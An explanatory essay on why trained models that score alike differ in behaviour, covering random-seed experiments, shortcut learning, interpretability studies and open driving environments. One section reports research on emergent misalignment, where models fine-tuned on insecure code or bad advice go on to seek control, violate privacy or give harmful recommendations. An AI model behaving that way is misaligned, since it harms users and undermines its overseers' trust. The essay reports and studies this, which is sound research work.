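In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They fine-tuned (further trained) each copy to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting values of a small classifier on top.

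All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples similar to the training data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to detect whether a model assumes that one sentence implies another because they share words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs that swapped the subject and object in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

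Some failures hardly varied between copies. When the first sentence was in the passive, as in "the student was stopped by the doctor", no copy correctly rejected the reversed claim more than 4% of the time. Comparing seeds therefore reveals only the questions on which the copies' answers differ. When training consistently produces the same wrong rule, all 100 copies agree, and their agreement could easily be mistaken for reliability.

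D'Amour and colleagues applied the same method to images, medicine and language. Their image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a much larger one that its developers had first trained on a far bigger image collection. Copies of the same model differed only in their random starting points. The table gives the average accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test and on four stress tests, each designed to probe a particular weakness. The standard deviation between copies, in percentage points, is in brackets.

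| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores among copies of ResNet-50 was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted images.

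The medical results were weaker but closer to practical use. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on that camera than on the ordinary test (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical error patterns on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera. Among ten copies of a skin-disease model, accuracy on one of the four skin types examined varied more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers call this result exploratory.

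Researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs to different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

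### Equally good models and the individual case

Statisticians knew of the problem before neural networks became common. In 2001, Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose test error is within a tolerance ε of that of a satisfactory reference model. The choice of ε depends on the application. Models in the set may still disagree on individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity.

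Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on as many as 10% of cases if their errors never overlap. One might refuse a loan that the other would grant, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that the applicant may then have grounds to question the decision. Similarly, the random seed used in training might determine whether a self-driving car detects a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

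According to theoretical work summarised in *VAR* (2025), finite data always allow several equally good models, and noise increases their number. Researchers can list all of these models for some simple model types, such as small decision trees, but can only sample them for neural networks. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) mentions changing the random seed as one way to sample them. Because experiments that vary the seed find only a sample, they tend to understate how many functions would fit the data.

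### Ink marks on skin lesions

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues in which a network that diagnoses skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they already judged cancerous. In use, the network would see lesions before any doctor had marked them.

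D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where a model that ignores the shortcut would score just as well as one that uses it, so the data favour neither. They do not count this case, because the best possible score on that data required using the ink. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on information missing from the photograph. More images from the same clinics would only have increased the model's reliance on the ink.

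The two problems have different remedies. A developer with an ink problem has to change the data, for example by photographing lesions before anyone marks them. If her pipeline is underspecified, it may already be able to return a good function, and a suitable stress test can help her find it. She may not know which problem she has, and a model can have both.

### Seeds in newer language models, cars and robots

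The original experiments used models that are small by today's standards. Newer results suggest that models trained with different random seeds now differ less in their average scores but still differ in rarer or more specific behaviour.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models trained with different random seeds differ in the probabilities they give to the next piece of text. Only the larger models grew more alike again late in training. Models agreed less on infrequent words than on frequent ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. But the measured effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points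 across the seeds, so researchers who used only one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

Larger models do not always vary less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. After removing the noise from a finite test set, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning is less stable.

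In driving, *CLOVER* (2026) reports that three seeds of a route planner differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines rule compliance, progress and comfort into one score. This is good evidence of stability. *PRISM* (2026) reports significant variance between runs of a different planner, especially in collision rates, and notes that papers in the field usually give a single run. The two results concern different systems, and because collisions are rare, a few extra ones can change the rate considerably. But a safety argument is about collisions, and a steady overall score does not establish that the collision rate is steady.

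Driving benchmarks have also rewarded shortcuts. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that planners without camera images scored competitively on nuScenes, a widely used dataset. They received little more than the car's own motion and a navigation command, which was enough because so many scenes consist of driving straight. Benchmark designers responded by removing near-trivial scenes or adding interactive ones, and a planner of this kind failed on the newer Bench2Drive. Planners that do receive images may still make little use of them. Earlier work cited in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found planners whose output barely changed when the images were severely corrupted, but changed a lot when the speed signal was altered. Some recent planners build on vision-language models, which process images and text together, and score better. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to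 Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether the gain comes from causal reasoning or from a new shortcut through language.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared four copies of SmolVLA, a pretrained robot policy, that were further trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. The task was to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. The copies' errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%. Each copy had ten runs on the real arm, and the four copies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of those runs.

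The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this, because the human operator moved the arm in every one of them. According to *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which covers the same experiments, the seed seems mainly to affect how strongly a copy learns the idle moment at the start of each demonstration. The experiments covered one task on one arm, with ten runs per copy, and copies of another policy, ACT, trained with different seeds differed no more than chance would explain. But the results show that a test set can lack the situation in which good and bad copies behave differently.

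*Colosseum V2* (2026) found that rewording the instructions lowered the success of ACT, a robot policy, by less than 1%, and suggests that ACT may ignore them. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to large robot datasets that combine many smaller ones, each with little variety and different from the others. If one laboratory filmed only drawers on a white table and another filmed only cups on a wooden one, a policy could choose its task from the colour of the table.

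### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning data cover even less of what a large language model can do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Most of this broad effect disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the framing must have changed how the model behaved on other subjects.

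This effect, known as emergent misalignment, occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Its form depends on the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations.

Examples of bad code underspecify how a model should answer a question about marriage, but one study suggests that the model's earlier training largely settles what they leave open. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuned models that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They varied the learning schedule and found no strong examples, though this does not prove that such models are out of reach. They could also predict the later behaviour from the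 model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. If earlier training does largely settle the behaviour, copies with different seeds might all misbehave alike, much as all 100 BERTs failed on passives.

Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost at once, but the length of the responses explained most of the improvement. This finding weakens claims about a deep change inside the model. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code and tests it only on code would still miss the change, whether or not it is deep.

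### When better scores carry over

Seed experiments can overstate the problem. Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too. The pattern held for satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard image collections, and across model structures, training times and training set sizes. A developer who improves a model's ordinary test score can therefore often expect gains on new data.

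This is compatible with the seed experiments because Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from weak to strong, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same ordinary score. Cowling's robot data allow both comparisons. Across 20 versions of ACT, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, lower held-out error correlated strongly with success on the arm (a rank correlation of −0.88, where −1 would be perfect). Among versions trained on the same number of demonstrations, the correlation disappeared, so held-out error didn't help in picking the best one. The error mostly reflected how much data a version was trained on.

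The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for one dataset of tissue samples. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse it, so that the models that do best on data like their training data do worst on data that differs from it.

Larger and more varied training sets narrow the choice more directly. In the toy example, each additional label halves the number of functions that fit, and labels for all 12 remaining inputs would leave one. The table above shows part of this benefit. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, and on ObjectNet two copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of images, against 51% for two copies of ResNet-50. Accuracy varied less between copies of BiT than between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated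 images, but more than twice as much on images with altered contrast.

### Test conditions that the training data already contained

A large training set can raise a model's stress-test score by teaching it something general or by including examples of the condition being tested. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web, seemed to have learned something general because it recognised objects in sketches and paintings. Earlier models, trained almost entirely on photographs, had failed to do this.

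Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how much of this ability came from drawings in the training data. They hand-labelled thousands of images, trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings and other renditions, and assembled a set of 57 million photographs. They trained one CLIP model on these photographs and another on 57 million random images from the same web collection, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests.

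The first model scored 39.7% on photographs and the second scored 37.0%. On renditions, the first scored 17.8% and the second 39.6%. So more than half of the second model's accuracy on renditions depended on having renditions, or images with some of their features, in its training data. The accuracy ratio between the two kinds of model stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

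Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still performed well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches, so a model that has never seen a particular sketch of a dog may still have seen a million other sketches.

The remaining 17.8% is evidence of some general learning. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The experiment covers one contrast between kinds of image and uses models much smaller than the largest in use. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for other contrasts but have not tested them.

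Training on examples of the test condition helps the people who rely on a component, but it makes the test score weaker evidence of how the component will handle unfamiliar conditions. A detector whose training images include plenty of dusk will find more people at dusk, which is what the car's passengers and the pedestrians need. But a web-scale collection may well also contain a person in a foam dinosaur suit. If it does, a developer who tests her detector on such a suit learns less about how it will handle the next strange costume than if the collection had contained none.

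## What internal representations reveal about a component's function

Testing a detector with a foam dinosaur suit shows only how it handles that costume. To predict how it will handle the next one, a developer could also look inside the network, much as a reviewer reads the braking rule. Researchers call this interpretability. It might describe the learned function in more useful terms than a file of parameters does, but it cannot supply the intended function, which the parameters do not contain. If someone had looked inside the skin-lesion network and found that it relied on surgical ink, a person would still have had to say that ink should not count.

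### How a layered network forms a representation

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. If h is the list at one layer, a typical next layer computes

h′ = σ(Wh + b)

where W and b are parameters and σ is a simple function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit. In image networks, units in the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later units combine these, so that two long vertical edges close together might produce a high value in a unit that responds to legs. The pattern of values at a layer is an internal representation if it stands for some property of the input.

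These patterns come from training, and nobody chooses them. The training program works backwards from the error in the final output to calculate each parameter's contribution to it. Training keeps a pattern that stands for legs if it helps the last layers draw the right boxes. A pattern that also included lamp posts would give the same loss if it worked just as well on the training images.

Representations can keep changing long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to divide numbers modulo 97, where counting starts again at zero after 96. The network solved at least 99% of its training problems within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near 0% for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Meanwhile,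 regular patterns were building up in the units' responses. Training accuracy was therefore almost the same before and after the network learned division, although its internals had visibly changed.

### Three features in two units

Interpretation would be easier if each unit stood for one thing. But a network may need more features than it has units, and it can store them as directions, meaning combinations of values across several units. Suppose two units have to carry three features, and training gives each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others:

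wheel = (1, 0), face = (−0.5, 0.87), sign = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit has the value 1 for a wheel and −0.5 for either a face or a sign, so its value alone does not distinguish a face from a sign. A later layer can recover a feature by multiplying each unit's value by the feature's number for that unit and adding the two results. For a picture with only a face, this gives 1 for "face" and −0.5 for the other two features. For a picture with a wheel and a face, the units have the values 0.5 and 0.87, and both features come out at only 0.5, so a later layer that counts a feature as present only above 0.75 misses both.

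Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It lets a network use fewer units and does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. But features that rarely occur together in the training images may often do so on the road. For example, a cyclist riding towards the camera shows a wheel and a face at once.

### Reading a representation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values. To find out whether a detector distinguishes children from adults, they can run the detector on labelled pictures, record the values h at one layer, and fit weights w and an offset c so that w·h + c is positive for children and negative for adults. A simpler method subtracts the average values for all pictures from the average for pictures of children, which gives a direction for "child". If either method separates children from adults in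 new pictures, that layer contains information that distinguishes them.

Probes can find only what someone thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder searches without a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a few directions out of a large set:

z = ReLU(Eh + e), ĥ = Dz + d, loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction ĥ, and the second penalises strong activity in z, which pushes most of its entries to zero. The columns of D are the candidate features, which people try to name by looking at the pictures that activate each one. A successful autoencoder would recover wheel, face and sign from the two units in the example above. But Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) note in *Do vision models know that three is three?* that it is unclear whether sparse autoencoders find the true directions.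 People also cannot use this method to name anything the reconstruction leaves out.

In an intervention, researchers change h while the network is running. They might remove the "child" direction. If the boxes around children then disappear while those around adults remain, the researchers have evidence that the detector uses that direction.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the formation of a representation, where a feature becomes readable from the network's internal values, from its use, where later computation depends on it. Probes test for formation, and interventions test for use. A safety argument also requires that the network keep using the information in the same way under untested conditions.

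### A taxi model and its street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, without giving them a map. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the model had to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed with altered distances, and a third from random walks.

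All three models almost always predicted a legal turn. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal values in 91% to 99% of cases, so by the usual measures the models had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues show that a program can make mostly legal moves without any information about the board. In an invented game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

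The researchers therefore used a harder test, which checked whether a model allowed the same continuations for two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained impossible streets that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors did not explain the result.

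The weakness became apparent in use when the shortest-route model had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half its turns were replaced.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the random-walk model. From the model's internal values, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but required different turns. They then edited the internal values, subtracting the direction that represented the taxi's real intersection and adding the one that represented the other intersection. In 200 tests, the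 model made the right turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never made that turn without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when they added the direction for a random intersection instead.

In the same experiment, a trained probe identified the current intersection with about 98% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions succeeded at most 59% of the time. A direction that works well for reading a network's values can still be a poor match for the directions the network uses in its computation.

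Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's illegal turns to superposition, since the model packs 4,516 intersection directions mostly into 244 of its 1,600 dimensions. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens while interference from the others grows, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. Such states made up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides in the test behind the impossible map. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

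In this model, then, the map was present and in use, but the model did not use it reliably in a situation that was rare in training. The other two models seem to have lacked a good map in the first place. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. (The probe's 91% counted positions along rides, whereas these figures count intersections.)

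### Orbits without forces

A model can also hold enough information for its original task and fail to apply the underlying law to a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

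F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the forces. Its predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to match them found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

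Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. They fine-tuned models on many small artificial datasets in which the answer depended only on the true state of the world, such as the position of the pieces in the board game Othello. A model that had learned to work from the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same position. The models did this only weakly, and tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. This makes sense for a model trained to predict legal moves, but it loses information that another task may need.

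Such grouping does not necessarily mean that the full state is missing. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represented intersections with the same legal turns with similar directions, even though it could tell most of them apart. This grouping made many mix-ups harmless, because the confused intersections allowed the same turns.

Design choices explain at least part of the failure on orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it started training with no information that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. They trained models on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates. When a model could use the last 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When a model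 could use only the last two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The model with 100 positions had learned something like Kepler's geometry of orbits, while the model with two had learned something like Newton's mechanics.

The model with the longer history also made smaller prediction errors, so a developer choosing by test score would pick the model with the less exact representation of force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would perform better on truly unfamiliar cases.

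### One concept in different kinds of picture

Sonthalia and colleagues' experiments are closer to the pedestrian detector. They tested whether each of 46 image networks represents a change, such as from two objects to three, in the same way in different kinds of picture. Using pictures of fingers, dots, spheres and handwritten digits, they paired each "two" with the most similar "three" of its kind and computed the difference in the network's final internal values. If these differences point the same way, the network has a direction for the change from two to three.

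Every network had such a direction within each kind of picture, but a direction from one kind carried over detectably to another in only 46.9% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figures were 97.8% within one kind and 18.3% across kinds. Networks with clearer directions within one kind of picture also tended to have more that carried over. Networks trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, did better than those trained on labels alone.

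A probe for "child" that works on SMIRK's simulated images might therefore fail on street photographs. The engineers' evidence from the simulated images would then not extend to the street. The detector might still recognize children there, since it could represent them along another direction.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw images. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position shows its complete behaviour in one image. The output of each internal unit can be drawn the same way, which makes the whole network visible.

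One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while a program mutated the networks that drew them. After many generations, this produced a network that drew a skull. The researchers then took a network with the same layout and random parameters and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

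Units in the bred network show symmetrical shapes, and changing a single parameter can raise or lower the mouth or make the skull wink. Most units in the trained network show irregular patches, with symmetry appearing only in the last layer, and changing a parameter warps the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one concept, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, in separate pieces, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

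The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues tried other combinations of units and when they shifted many parameters at once in random directions. These checks matter because superposition can make single units look disorderly even when their combinations are tidy, which could by itself explain why the two networks look so different. Their evidence about large models is much weaker. In three trials each, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly and always got chickens, ducks and geese wrong. They acknowledge that such signs fade in newer models, but argue that the fractures may persist unseen, as they do in the skull network. That is possible, but it means that good behaviour cannot count as evidence against the hypothesis.

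Sheppard and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the skull comparison, have since found a way to influence a network's internal organisation. They train an autoencoder to compress the network's internal values and reward the network when those values are easy to compress. With this reward, a network that draws a butterfly produces nearly the same picture from much more regular parts. On the division problems, networks trained this way reached 99% on held-out problems in about a twelfth of the steps needed without it. This is some evidence that internal order helps learning, although the tasks are tiny.

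### Whether capable models become alike inside

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more similar, even between image and language models, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, a new training run is less likely to produce a network with unfamiliar internal representations.

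Different networks have different units, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents as similar. One method gives the same n items to two networks, finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each network, and counts how many neighbours the networks share. Unrelated networks would share k/(n − 1) of these neighbours by chance, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. Other methods compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Their chance level rises with the number of units, so networks can look more alike just because they are larger. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks.

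Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the items of one network, so that a picture of a dog might be matched with a caption about a bus, and measuring how similar the networks still appeared. After the correction, methods that compare all pairs no longer showed most of the growth in similarity. The networks still had similar items as neighbours, but the distances between those items differed. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for picking the best layers can remove the overall trend, so whether networks converge on a larger scale remains open.

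Researchers also disagree about what similarity between models' representations means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models converge to. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more alike than trained ones on one measure (0.864 versus 0.612), which suggests that part of the similarity comes from their common design. Trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

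*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the most important point for an open environment, that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others. A finding of convergence therefore applies only to the inputs that researchers compared. Networks can also agree on something that people do not want. For example, two detectors might both represent a picture of a woman on a bus shelter much as they represent real women on the pavement, and both draw a box around the picture.

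### Whether behaviour alone matters

Engineers could ignore a detector's internals if they could test it on every input and would never modify it, because the detector affects a car's passengers and the people in front of it only through its outputs. The skull example seems to support ignoring the internals, since the two networks give the same colour for every pixel.

Engineers can test a pedestrian detector on only a tiny share of the possible images, and they retrain the network when they collect new ones. The two skulls stopped matching as soon as someone changed a parameter, and retraining changes millions of parameters.

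The objection still has force, because behavioural tests exposed the flaws in the taxi and orbit models. The probe's 91% on the shortest-route model would have reassured anyone who relied on it. Looking inside the models helped most with finding the cause of their errors. A developer who saw only the random-walk model's bad routes might have concluded that it needed to learn the streets again, but Beckmann and colleagues' analysis points to training it on long rides far from their destinations.

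### How much researchers can explain

The same analysis gives an unusually complete account of a model's failures, with four kinds of failure covering 93.5% of the illegal moves in one test. But this figure describes only the model's errors, not its behaviour as a whole. The model also had only eight possible moves and about 4,500 intersections, and the researchers had the true map. Sheppard and colleagues describe the representations in neural networks generally as "still largely opaque", but note a recent suggestion that they may be easier to understand than researchers had thought.

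No one has a correct description of the concept "pedestrian" to check a detector against. The percentage of the detector's behaviour that researchers can explain would also depend on the images they used. Features that account for nearly all its detections on sunny country roads might account for far fewer in a city at night.

Interpretability can therefore reduce implicit uncertainty but not eliminate it. It works best for discovering a particular dependence, such as reliance on ink, because one good intervention can reveal it. Showing that a network depends on nothing else unwanted would require an account of everything it uses. Engineers without that account can resolve part of their uncertainty about the detector, but they become uncertain whether their explanation uses the right concepts and whether the same mechanism operates on other streets. This is often an improvement, because the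 new questions are easier to test. For example, a developer who finds that her detector relies heavily on people's feet knows to test it on people standing behind parked cars.

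## Why the relevant conditions of an open environment cannot all be listed

A developer would like to test a detector under every condition that could affect it, such as people standing behind parked cars, but nobody can list all of those conditions for an open context like a city street. Simon Burton, a safety engineer then at Bosch, gave two reasons in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020): the environment is too complicated and unpredictable to specify fully at design time, and it keeps changing afterwards.

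### Chess, a factory cell and a city street

An environment can be very difficult without being open. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions and an opponent who is trying to win, but the rules specify which pieces exist and how they move, and nothing else can affect the game. Randomness and hidden information do not make an environment open either. A backgammon player doesn't know what the dice will show, but she can list all 36 outcomes and their probabilities. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, but they know that all the cards come from the same pack of 52. A programmer can list everything that might matter in each of these games before play begins, even if no computer could work through every possible game.

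In a fenced factory cell, engineers can list nearly all the relevant conditions. Suppose a robot arm lifts crates off a conveyor belt and stacks them, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when someone enters. Engineers can list the crate sizes, the belt speeds and the ways a crate may arrive crooked. Their list will not be quite complete, since the roof could leak onto the belt, but the fence keeps out most of what they would struggle to foresee. A city street has no such barrier, so they cannot list everything that may appear there, which could include dogs, parades and furniture that has fallen off a van.

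Even chess becomes less closed when a robot plays it on a café table with a camera and an arm. Sunlight might make a bishop look like a pawn, or the opponent might put the sugar bowl on the board. The rules of chess are the same, but the robot now also has to handle physical conditions that the rules don't cover.

Openness is therefore a matter of degree. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) rates it as part of a framework for classifying AI systems. The framework rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions. Six concern the system's design, its tasks and its independence from people, and two concern its environment. The first of these two, environmental diversity, is at level 0 when the system is the only element in the environment. At level 2 there are a few types of element and few interactions between them, and at level 5 both the types and their possible interactions are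 unbounded. The second, environmental dynamism, depends on the frequency, speed and magnitude of change, and reaches level 5 when at least two of these are high.

By these descriptions, the factory cell would score about 2 for diversity and the city street 5. Chess could score 4 although it is completely closed, because it has six types of piece and many interactions between them. So only level 5 means that an environment is open in the strict sense, and the lower levels measure how rich it is. Porter and colleagues also tell users to rate only the environment that the system can detect. This keeps the rating practical, but a car with poor sensors could get a lower score than a better-equipped car on the same icy street, even though the ice is equally slippery for both.

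### Ordinary things in new combinations

One argument for the impossibility of a complete list starts from the number of combinations. If condition i can take k_i values, then d conditions have

k_1 × k_2 × … × k_d

combinations. For twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, dusk and roadworks, this is again just over a million. If a car had to drive for ten seconds in each combination, it would need about 121 days for 20 conditions and about 350,000 years for 40.

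Combinations matter when they change what the car should do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then continue. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may contain too few examples of these two scenes for a network to learn the difference.

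The number of combinations shows that nobody can test every case, but it doesn't show that nobody can list the conditions. A list of 20 conditions takes up 20 lines, however many ways the conditions can combine. Chess has far more positions than these conditions have combinations, yet it is not an open environment.

Multiplying the conditions also overcounts, because many combinations never occur. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors by 14 activities, six angles of tilt and three levels of movement. That gives 252 combinations, but only 78 appeared in the data. Some of the other 174 may be impossible, such as lying down with an upright chest. Others may be too rare to appear in 1,533 five-second recordings, and the data alone cannot show which are impossible and which are rare.

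### Relevance depends on the system

A stronger argument is that engineers cannot tell which conditions belong on the list until they know the system. Poddey and colleagues made this point about sensors with their example of roadside metal and radar. With a learned component, the relevant conditions also depend on the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The colour of a coat was therefore a relevant condition for that system, though it might not have been for one with the same camera and different training images.

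Engineers would therefore have to finish training the component before they could finish the list, and might have to revise the list whenever they retrained the component. Some entries would be ordinary. Koopman counts anything that the training data under-represent as an edge case, however common it is on the road. If a company keeps its data-collection cars away from construction zones, high-visibility vests are an edge case for its system.

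Sampling does not easily solve this problem. A statistical argument needs a representative sample, one that reflects the whole in the respects that matter. A developer can match her test drives to weather records and traffic counts, but she will not think of matching coat colours unless she knows that they matter. A random sample of the car's future journeys would match them even if she did not know this, but she cannot sample journeys that have not happened yet.

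In *Circumscription* (1980), the AI researcher John McCarthy described a similar difficulty, which he called the qualification problem. He was considering programs that represent their knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce what to do. Suppose such a program has to decide whether someone can cross a river in a rowboat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However many requirements the programmer adds, someone will think of another. The requirements also depend on how the person crosses, since someone crossing by helicopter needs no oars.

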